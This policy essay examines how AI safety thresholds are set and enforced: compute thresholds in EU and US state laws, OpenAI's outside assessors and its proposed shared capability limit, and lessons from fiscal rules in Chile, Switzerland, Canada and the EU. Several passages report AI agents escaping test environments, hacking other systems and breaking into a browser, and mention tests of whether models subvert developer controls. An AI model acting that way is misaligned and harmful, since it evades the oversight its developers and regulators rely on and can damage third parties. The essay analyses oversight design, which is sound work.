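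A voluntary stop also lacks some of the effects a trigger has before it fires. Unlike Anthropic's old policy, it gives staff no reason to build safeguards early. Nobody can prepare for a condition that depends only on the chief executive's judgment, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic doing the same.

Training can currently start whenever Anthropic is satisfied. To make the delay more like a trigger, Anthropic would have to publish, before January, which security and alignment results would let training begin and who outside the company would check them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company already plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development that month.

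## Who sets the thresholds in AI law

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Developers can't rewrite these laws as they can their own safety policies, which need only their board's agreement. Legislators set the thresholds that determine which models and companies the laws cover, but mostly left the companies to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

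### Which models and companies the laws cover

The main metric is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must test and secure it more thoroughly. The American laws set the threshold at $10^{26}$. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

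The state laws put their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In California and New York, smaller developers of equally large models still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue in the previous year | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
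| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations | No test | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Over $500 million | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $10^{26}$ | Over $500 million | Legislature |

Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, so they know early whether a law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

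As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models. Suppose $10^{26}$ operations cost $100 million today and the price halves every two years. In six years, the same training run would cost $12.5 million, which many more companies could afford. Early stock-market circuit breakers had the same problem because they were set at a fixed number of index points, so smaller percentage drops triggered them as the index rose.

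Better algorithms make the threshold miss capable models. Let $C_0$ be the compute a model needs today to reach some dangerous ability, $K$ the legal threshold and $h$ the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed. A developer can reach that ability without crossing the threshold after

$$t = h\,\log_2\frac{C_0}{K}.$$

If training a model with a given ability takes $8\times10^{26}$ operations today and that number halves every year, the American laws could stop covering new models with the ability after three years. The EU's lower threshold would cover them for 6.3 years, but it would also cover a larger number of harmless models in the meantime.

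The two kinds of drift don't cancel out. In this example, the American laws would cover far more models after three years but still miss new ones with the ability that originally worried legislators. The leading models would probably remain covered, because their developers spend the savings on larger training runs. The laws would miss smaller models that catch up later. California's legislators foresaw this and wrote in the law's findings that such models might need further legislation.

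Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses once it is running. For example, the computing power GPT-6 Astra used during the 29 hours it spent breaking into a browser does not count toward the threshold.

Revenue is easy to check from company accounts, but it has little to do with what a model can do. A new company with rich investors and no sales could train a dangerous model without having to publish a framework. New York's second test was originally based on compute spending instead. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model also had to cost more than $100 million in compute. As hardware got cheaper, that test would have covered fewer models of any given size. The state replaced it with California's revenue test before the law took effect.

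By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update these definitions, though only the Legislature can act on the advice. The department has to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is a sensible concern because developers do the counting.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. These powers make it easier to correct for a threshold that has become too high or too low, but they also make it easier for the Commission to raise the threshold under pressure from companies or foreign governments.

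### When safeguards are due

California and New York define the catastrophe they want to prevent as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must come after a model has given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The laws don't define what a model must be able to do before a developer has to act.

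California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, and how it applies safeguards when a model reaches them. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same clause on thresholds, except that it requires the description to be "in detail". A company could probably set a very high threshold and still comply, as long as it described the threshold and followed its own rules.

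New York's law was stricter at first. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the original ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the ban required a definite response that the developer couldn't revise. The amended law drops the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

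The remaining provisions still make a company's promises enforceable. California and New York both require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. This also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which they are less likely to break. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework to meet the California and EU rules, so a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy may not be enforceable.

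A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which turned its strictest requirements into recommendations, would have complied, since the company published both the text and its reasons. On a literal reading, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would have trouble hiding the change, though, because it must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model.

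The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks for more. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must

- define measurable levels of risk, based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached;
- explain how it chose them and which safeguards each one requires;
- cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation; and
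- give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of any change, with a record of what changed and why.

These rules address some of the weaknesses in company policies. Anthropic never defined its ASL-4 safeguards, but a signatory now has to plan for a level its model hasn't yet reached. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code appeared, but as a signatory it can't drop manipulation from its EU duties in the same way. Companies still choose where each level begins, though, and the AI Office has to be willing to challenge a bad choice.

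### Regulators and auditors

The Commission has been able to make such a challenge since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require safeguards and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

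No model result triggers these powers automatically, so they will have no effect if the Commission chooses not to use them. The EU's deficit rules are a discouraging precedent, because ministers set Spain's and Portugal's fines at zero. The first test of the Commission's powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to such testing. If they are right, the act covers a model less well during development, when some of the worst accidents could happen, than after customers start using it.

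Illinois relies on private auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that, from January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, to check its compliance and internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. The bill had support from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

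An auditor could find that a developer skipped a test or misreported a result. But the audit checks compliance with the law, which lets developers set their own thresholds, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report. The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors itself, but it would have few to choose from, because most people who know how to test these models work for developers or depend on them for access.

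Cost is a weaker objection to the audits. They apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so even a $5 million audit would cost them less than 1% of revenue. The staff time needed to comply with differing state rules could cost more than the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June, under which Congress would write recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law. That would simplify compliance, but developers would still set the capability thresholds unless Congress added its own.

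*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December, reports that three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the federal government block dangerous models. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a particular model, but wouldn't set binding safety standards for developers in general.
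- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's approach would most change who bears the burden of doubt. If tests left a regulator unsure whether a model was dangerous, it would stay unreleased until someone settled the question or the regulator decided to accept the risk. That might keep useful models off the market for months, especially if the regulator had too few experts to review them. A regulator in the Commerce Department would probably answer to the president, who could dismiss an official for an unwelcome decision, as Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

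Companies may not oppose all of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI wants itself and its competitors to face common tests and a mandatory check of each model's alignment before release. But Congress has little time left this term.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has meanwhile let in four organizations as embedded evaluators by agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the description of each organization's work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add the terms of their own pilots.

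| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, without payment from OpenAI |
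| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors examine how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, which could reveal that a safeguard doesn't work. No assessor is assigned to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI still sets its own thresholds and measures its models against them.

OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can see. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages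 and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The publication terms are better than simple censorship. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI turned down. Outsiders can therefore see that something is missing, although not what it is.

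Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those could be the most important findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face accident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's management, will receive Transluce's unredacted report, but the public won't.

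Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of how a model broke into a browser could help criminals, and training methods are valuable to competitors. But confidentiality can also cover information that seems much less dangerous to release. In a review of OpenAI's testing methods, METR (2025) had recommended that the company provide clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. OpenAI considered drafts confidential, so it asked METR to delete a reference to differences between drafts that bore on how it had followed up on this recommendation. METR kept its conclusions, but readers lost evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the advice.

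A regulator could receive the secret details without publishing them. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it exempts the summaries from public records requests. But the summaries come from the developers, so an outside assessor who could report directly to the state would add an independent source of information.

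Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Transluce's terms let it complain to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but don't let it delay a model. OpenAI could also end the experiment by not renewing it. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

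### A limit shared by competitors

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model.

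If all the leading developers joined, the proposal would overcome the objection that a company achieves little by pausing alone. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have less reason to relax their own rules in response to careless competitors.

One of the metrics would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th word that actually comes next, its perplexity over $N$ words is

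$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1}\times\frac{1}{p_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

Suppose a model gives the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of their inverses is 256, and the fourth root of that is 4, which is the model's perplexity. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

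Using perplexity would correct one fault of the compute thresholds, because perplexity falls when a new algorithm produces a better model from the same training compute. But much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore also become less accurate over time, which is a good reason to combine it with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

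Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text. Models predict fragments of words, and different models use different fragments. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 200, the first could have a perplexity of 16 and the second a perplexity of 4. Evaluators can fix this by calculating the score per character. They would also have to keep the test text secret, because a model that had seen it in training would score too well. Somebody independent would need to hold the text and run the test, or each developer would again be measuring its own model.

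OpenAI's proposal leaves the most important choices open. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's post, notes that the company specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. It also says that the limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the post, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

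That is too harsh for a first proposal, since a permanent limit might be as badly chosen as the early company thresholds were. But the words "relative to people" could create a serious loophole. If the comparison is with people who use the latest AI tools, each new model raises the level that the next one may reach. OpenAI avoided this in its biology threshold by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

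The developers who agreed on a limit could also agree to raise it, and a developer that never joined the agreement could ignore it. Competition law may also complicate the agreement, because rivals would be coordinating on how good their products may become. A government could solve part of this by writing the limit into law and giving another body the power to measure it, but legislators would have to choose the number, which state legislators have so far avoided.

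## Designs that have kept triggers working

Chile's budget rule has relied partly on numbers from outside experts since the early 2000s. Switzerland protects its rule by putting it in the constitution. Canada uses a table of small steps instead of a single threshold, and the EU has made penalties harder for governments to vote down. None of these designs protects every part of a trigger, and some have probably lasted because influential groups like the results.

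### Chile's expert panels

Chile's government earns a lot from copper when the price is high and much less when it falls. Since 2000 it has therefore set a target for the structural balance, an estimate of what the budget balance would be if copper and the economy were both at their long-run levels. Let $b^*$ be the target as a share of GDP, $P$ the copper price, $\bar P$ its long-run level and $g$ the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. If $a$ and $e$ measure how much revenue copper and output bring in, the actual balance must be at least

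$$b = b^* + a(P-\bar P) + e\,g.$$

Suppose the target is zero, output is on trend, copper sells for $4 a pound and its long-run price is $3. If each extra dollar on the copper price brings in revenue worth 2% of GDP, the government must run a surplus of 2% of GDP. A finance minister who could choose the long-run price would be tempted to choose $4 and spend the surplus. Chile therefore has one panel of experts estimate the long-run copper price each year and another estimate trend output.

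Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. American and British three-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the actual deficits, which means both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear.

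The EU's deficit rule seems to have made forecasts worse. In the countries it covered, forecasts two years ahead became more optimistic by about 0.5% of GDP for every 1% that output was above trend, about twice the figure for all 33 countries. Governments could apparently meet the rule by predicting that a boom would last.

Chile's forecasts erred towards pessimism, with budget balances on average 1.4% of GDP better than forecast a year earlier. Frankel credits the panels, and argues in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011) that the budget rule would not have been enough without them. But the Chilean data run from 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only about the last ten of those years. South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were also too pessimistic on average, without panels like Chile's.

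The copper boom of 2003–2008 is better evidence. The government saved most of the extra revenue, although this made it very unpopular, and by 2007 Chile was a net creditor. When recession came in 2009, the government could afford to spend heavily, and its poll ratings rose sharply. The panels had made it harder to treat the high copper price as permanent, though Frankel also credits the politicians who resisted pressure to spend.

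Since then Chile has often missed its targets. Radio UChile (2026) reported that the president of Chile's fiscal council, an independent watchdog created in 2019, counted structural deficits in 16 of the last 18 years. Torres (2026) compares recent targets with results, as percentages of GDP.

| Year | Target for the structural balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| 2023 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
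| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.3 |
| 2025 | −1.1, later changed to −1.6 | −3.7 |

The council's *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025) called the 2024 deviation from the structural balance target extraordinary for a year without a crisis, and the next deviation was larger.

Much of the trouble came from numbers that the panels don't control. The finance ministry forecasts tax revenue, and the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026) explains that the council checks the structural calculation but doesn't evaluate how the ministry forecasts actual revenue. The ministry had expected a law against tax evasion to raise 0.73% of GDP in 2026, and now expects 0.12%. The council blames two decades of worsening structural balances on spending commitments based on optimistic tax assumptions of this kind. It also found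 that the budget office had applied the official method correctly, so a government can follow the method and still miss by a wide margin.

The government also sets the target, by decree. The deficit target for 2026 rose from 0.3% of GDP to 0.5% and then to 1.1% (CEF Análisis, 2026). In October 2025 the council told senators that the budget office already expected to miss the 2025 target, which the government had only just relaxed (Senado de Chile, 2025). A new administration then chose 2.6% for 2026, under a new method of calculation.

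The old and new targets use different methods, so they cannot be compared directly. In May 2026 the budget office projected a deficit of 3.7% under the old method and 2.8% under the new one. The new target of 2.6% therefore corresponds to about 3.5% under the old method, more than three points looser than the first target for the same year. The administration had inherited a large deficit, so the old target was hardly realistic.

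The ministry had good reasons to change the method. When copper prices rose, the old method subtracted more than the government had gained, which made the structural balance look worse. The council had recommended several of the changes. But a better method can still be convenient for the government, as it was in Argentina, where investors could at least go to court. An opposition analysis found that the new method would also reduce how far the government missed its targets in 2023–2025 (Valdenegro, 2026, *Informe de la oposición calcula que cambio metodológico impulsado por Hacienda*). By October, the ministry expected to beat its 2026 target with a deficit of 2.3% (Alonso, 2026, *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta*).

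The panels protect two important pieces of data, but not the target or the response. The panels may have survived partly because a government that dislikes the result can change the target instead of the panels.

An AI company could ask a similar panel to set the score on a virology test at which a model counts as dangerous. The panel would need to see the raw results and be able to order more tests, because a company that controls how hard its testers push a model can keep the score low. Its members would also need fixed terms that the company couldn't cut short, similar to the legal protection Frankel suggested for budget panels.

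It would be harder to check the panel's judgments. Economists can compare an estimate of the long-run copper price with later prices, but people seldom learn whether a model could have helped someone build a weapon. Panel members could instead predict the results of laboratory trials before the trials finish, which would at least show whose judgment deserves trust.

### The Swiss debt brake

Switzerland's debt brake limits federal spending to what the government would collect in a normal year. According to Swissinfo, 85% of voters backed it, and it has applied since 2003. If $R$ is expected revenue, $Y$ expected output and $Y^*$ trend output, the spending ceiling is

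$$G = R\times\frac{Y^*}{Y}.$$

Suppose the government expects to collect 80 billion francs. If output is 2% below trend, it may spend $80/0.98 \approx 81.6$ billion and run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If output is 2% above trend, it may spend only $80/1.02 \approx 78.4$ billion and must run a surplus. The ceiling rises with revenue, so it doesn't become outdated as the economy grows, just as percentage-based market halts don't become outdated when share prices rise.

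At the end of each year, the government compares its spending with the ceiling and records the difference in a compensation account. If it was allowed to spend 81.6 billion and spent 82.1 billion, it enters a debit of 0.5 billion. Once the account as a whole is in deficit, the government has to make up the shortfall in later years. The Federal Finance Administration describes this requirement as a sanction.

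The Swiss parliament can raise the spending ceiling in extraordinary circumstances if an absolute majority of the members of each chamber agrees. It did so for the pandemic and for refugees from Ukraine. The extra spending is recorded in a second account, the amortization account, and the government has to offset it later. In the US, Congress sets its Pay-As-You-Go balances to zero when they would trigger spending cuts, so nothing has to be repaid after an override.

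The Federal Finance Administration's figures for 2024 show how the accounts work together. The economy was slightly below trend, so the formula allowed a deficit of 504 million francs. The ordinary budget instead had a surplus of 817 million, which was 1,321 million better than the limit. Subtracting the 897 million deficit on extraordinary items left 424 million, which reduced the debt on the amortization account from 27.2 billion to 26.8 billion. In *Compliance with the debt brake*, the administration expects 2027 to be the first year in seven without extraordinary spending, partly because the cost of supporting Ukrainian refugees will move into the regular budget.

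Critics think the brake is too strict. The economist Marius Brülhart told Swissinfo that it is the strictest in the world, and that legislators made it stricter still in the law that implements it. Even a debt that stayed the same in francs would fall from 20% of GDP to about 15% in ten years if GDP grew by 3% a year. The government often spends less than the ceiling, which reduces the debt further.

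The compensation account had a credit of 20 billion francs in 2024, but the government can't draw on it in a bad year. Alliance Sud, which campaigns on development policy, points out that the account is only a record and that surpluses must go toward paying off debt. Overspending therefore forces the government to restrain spending later, but underspending doesn't give it money to pay for later projects.

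Avenir Suisse (2024), a free-market think tank, replies that federal spending per person has risen by about 20% in real terms since 2003, that investment has held steady and that the country saves over 4 billion francs a year in interest. This is a good answer to the claim that the brake has starved the government. But Avenir Suisse also says that spending was able to rise because tax revenue grew faster than the economy, which made the rule fairly easy to obey. Obeying it may now be getting harder. Swissinfo's *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake* describes growing demands from the army, the railways and the pension system.

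The Swiss constitution protects the basic rule, and the accounts protect the response by making the government repay what it overspends. The data have less protection, because the government produces its own revenue forecasts. Popular support probably matters as much as the design. *The Swiss Debt Brake* (Beljean and Geier 2013), written while both worked for the finance administration, cites polls showing broad and lasting support for careful budgeting. Frankel concluded in 2017 slides that deficit ceilings and debt brakes usually fail in the countries that try them. A country that copied the Swiss rule without similar public support might well get a different result.

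The Swiss accounts may be the most useful part for AI companies to copy. A company that released a model before finishing the required safeguards would have to complete the missing work before training its next model. Safety work has no common unit like the franc, but companies might measure what they owe in time, so that 30 days without the required monitoring would delay the next training run by 30 days.

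This would only suit small lapses, since a later delay can't make up for a catastrophe. The obligation would also have to be in a law or a contract that the company couldn't amend alone. Otherwise the company could cancel the obligation by rewriting its policy.

### Canada's graded table

In Canada, a jobless person needs fewer hours of past work to qualify for unemployment benefits in regions with high unemployment, and can draw them for longer. Unédic (2023), France's unemployment insurance body, dates the link between benefit length and regional unemployment to 1971 and the variable entry requirement to the late 1970s. Part of the table looks like this:

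| Regional unemployment rate | Hours of work needed | Weeks of benefits for someone with just enough hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or less | 700 | 14 |
| Over 6%, up to 7% | 665 | 15 |
| Over 7%, up to 8% | 630 | 17 |
| Over 9%, up to 10% | 560 | 20 |
| Over 11%, up to 12% | 490 | 23 |

Each step lowers the requirement by 35 hours, about a week's work, down to the minimum of 420 listed on the government page *Employment Insurance (EI) and Violations*.

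A small change in the data therefore has a small effect on most people. NBjobs' *New Brunswick Labour Force Statistics* (2024) put unemployment in the region of Fredericton, Moncton and Saint John at 5.7%, so workers there needed 700 hours to qualify for benefits. A month later, *New Brunswick Labour Force Statistics* (2025) put it at 6.4%, so the requirement fell to 665 hours and the minimum number of weeks of benefits rose from 14 to 15. In Arizona in 2020, a change of about the same size ended 13 weeks of extended benefits for everyone.

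But the table doesn't remove the cliff for people close to the cutoff. Someone in Moncton with 680 hours would have received nothing in December 2024 and at least 15 weeks of benefits a month later. The requirement also stops changing at both ends of the table. For example, it stays at 700 hours even if a region's unemployment rate doubles from 3% to 6%.

Where the government draws regional boundaries also affects who qualifies for benefits and for how long. According to the fish harvesters' union in Newfoundland and Labrador (FFAW, 2024), people in St. John's needed 630 hours of work to qualify in June 2024 and could receive benefits for up to 40 weeks. People in the rest of the province needed 490 hours and could receive benefits for up to 45 weeks. The rule depends on where people live, so if two colleagues each worked 500 hours in the same fish plant, one could qualify and the other could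 not. People on Prince Edward Island have argued about the same issue since 2014, when the federal government split the island into two regions, Charlottetown and everywhere else.

Larger regions would put fewer neighbors on opposite sides of a boundary, but they can hide local trouble. Restigouche-Albert, for example, is named after two counties at opposite ends of New Brunswick, and a single rate may describe neither well. Smaller regions fit local conditions better, but fewer people answer the survey in each, so the rates fluctuate more. The graded table limits the harm from those fluctuations.

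The table spreads the response over many thresholds, so there is less to gain from fighting over any one of them, but it doesn't protect the data. It has probably lasted for half a century partly because regions with high unemployment gain from it and the whole country pays. Unédic notes that the 1971 reform shifted money between regions and raised costs, and that the federal government stopped contributing in 1990. Workers and employers nationwide now provide the money. An American state, by contrast, normally pays half the cost of its own extended benefits.

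A trigger with graded responses could ease the pressure over test results that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. The first step might only add monitoring, the second limit who can use the model, and the third delay release by a month. Each decision would then be easier to accept, and a slightly inaccurate test score would do less harm.

For this to work, the scores would have to distinguish levels of danger between "harmless" and "dangerous". Many biology tests no longer do, so strong models are stuck at the end of the scale, like a Canadian region below 6%. Partial safeguards would also have to give partial protection. Monitoring can expand gradually, but a half-completed security plan helps little once thieves have copied a model. Someone would also have to draw boundaries, such as whether a model with new tools is still the same model.

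### Reverse majority voting in the EU

Before 2011, a fine under the EU's deficit rules needed a qualified majority of finance ministers in favor, so a minority could block it. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) reversed this for countries that use the euro. A sanction the European Commission recommends now stands unless a qualified majority votes against it.

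Suppose 18 governments have one vote each and a qualified majority is 12. (Real votes also take population into account.) If seven support a fine and 11 oppose it, the fine fails under the normal procedure, which requires 12 votes to approve it, but stands under the reverse procedure, which requires 12 votes to block it.

Seng and Biesenbender (2012) predicted that the change would make the Commission much more powerful at punishing governments that broke the rules, and Seikel (2016) argued that it had shifted the balance of power toward the Commission. On paper it clearly had, but the change has yet to produce a fine for a deficit itself. In 2016 the Commission recommended zero fines for Spain and Portugal, so the ministers never needed a majority to block fines.

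The reform made it harder for one group to cancel the response and gave the Commission more say over whether to punish at all. The Commission has to work with the governments it would fine, and may not have thought punishment appropriate. Reverse voting has survived so far, but governments have had little reason to fight a power that the Commission hasn't used against them.

Researchers disagree over whether fines could ever work. Dermine and Larch (2023), in *Solving the enforcement dilemma of the EU fiscal rules*, reject the view that sanctions on governments are nearly impossible, and think it risky to assume so. Debrun and Jonung (2018), in *Under Threat*, argue that a large fine lacks credibility because it would do more harm than good in most situations. Frankel points out that it would also increase the deficit of a country whose deficit is already too large.

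Debrun and Jonung argue that a rule can have only two of three qualities: simplicity, flexibility and enforceability. A simple rule that officials strictly enforce will sometimes require a foolish policy. Writing in an exception for every such case makes the rule too complicated for the public to understand, while keeping it simple and tolerating sensible exceptions makes strict enforcement impossible. In *Second-Generation Fiscal Rules* (2018), Eyraud, Debrun and colleagues found that reforms after the 2008 financial crisis had added both exceptions and enforcement, which made the rules more complicated without improving compliance. They also found that rules can reduce deficits even when governments break them.

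Debrun and Jonung prefer a simple benchmark, no automatic penalty and an independent council that loudly criticizes governments that stray from the benchmark. They note that lenders charge a country more once the EU opens a deficit procedure against it, so a public finding can hurt even without a fine. Chile's experience suggests this approach has limits. Its fiscal council warned the government repeatedly, but the government missed its target by a wider margin each year from 2023 to 2025. In October 2026, the council put the chance that public debt will pass its prudent level within three years at over 50%, according to Cooperativa's *CFA* (2026).

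AI companies could reverse the default in a similar way. At OpenAI, an internal group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Under a reverse vote, safeguards would take effect when an outside evaluator found that a model had crossed a threshold, unless, say, two-thirds of the board voted against them and published their reasons. The evaluator would need the right to make a finding without the company's permission, which OpenAI's outside assessors don't have. Otherwise the company could avoid the vote by blocking the finding, much as the Commission spared the ministers a vote in 2016.

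An evaluator could also fire the trigger too readily. In the simple model of false alarms and misses, someone who loses nothing from a false alarm has a reason to act at any probability of danger above zero. If evaluators fired the trigger whenever they couldn't rule out a danger, the board might get used to voting them down, as Congress did with its budget cuts. A company and its evaluator would therefore have to agree beforehand how likely a danger must be for a finding to count, and who decides when the tests are inconclusive.
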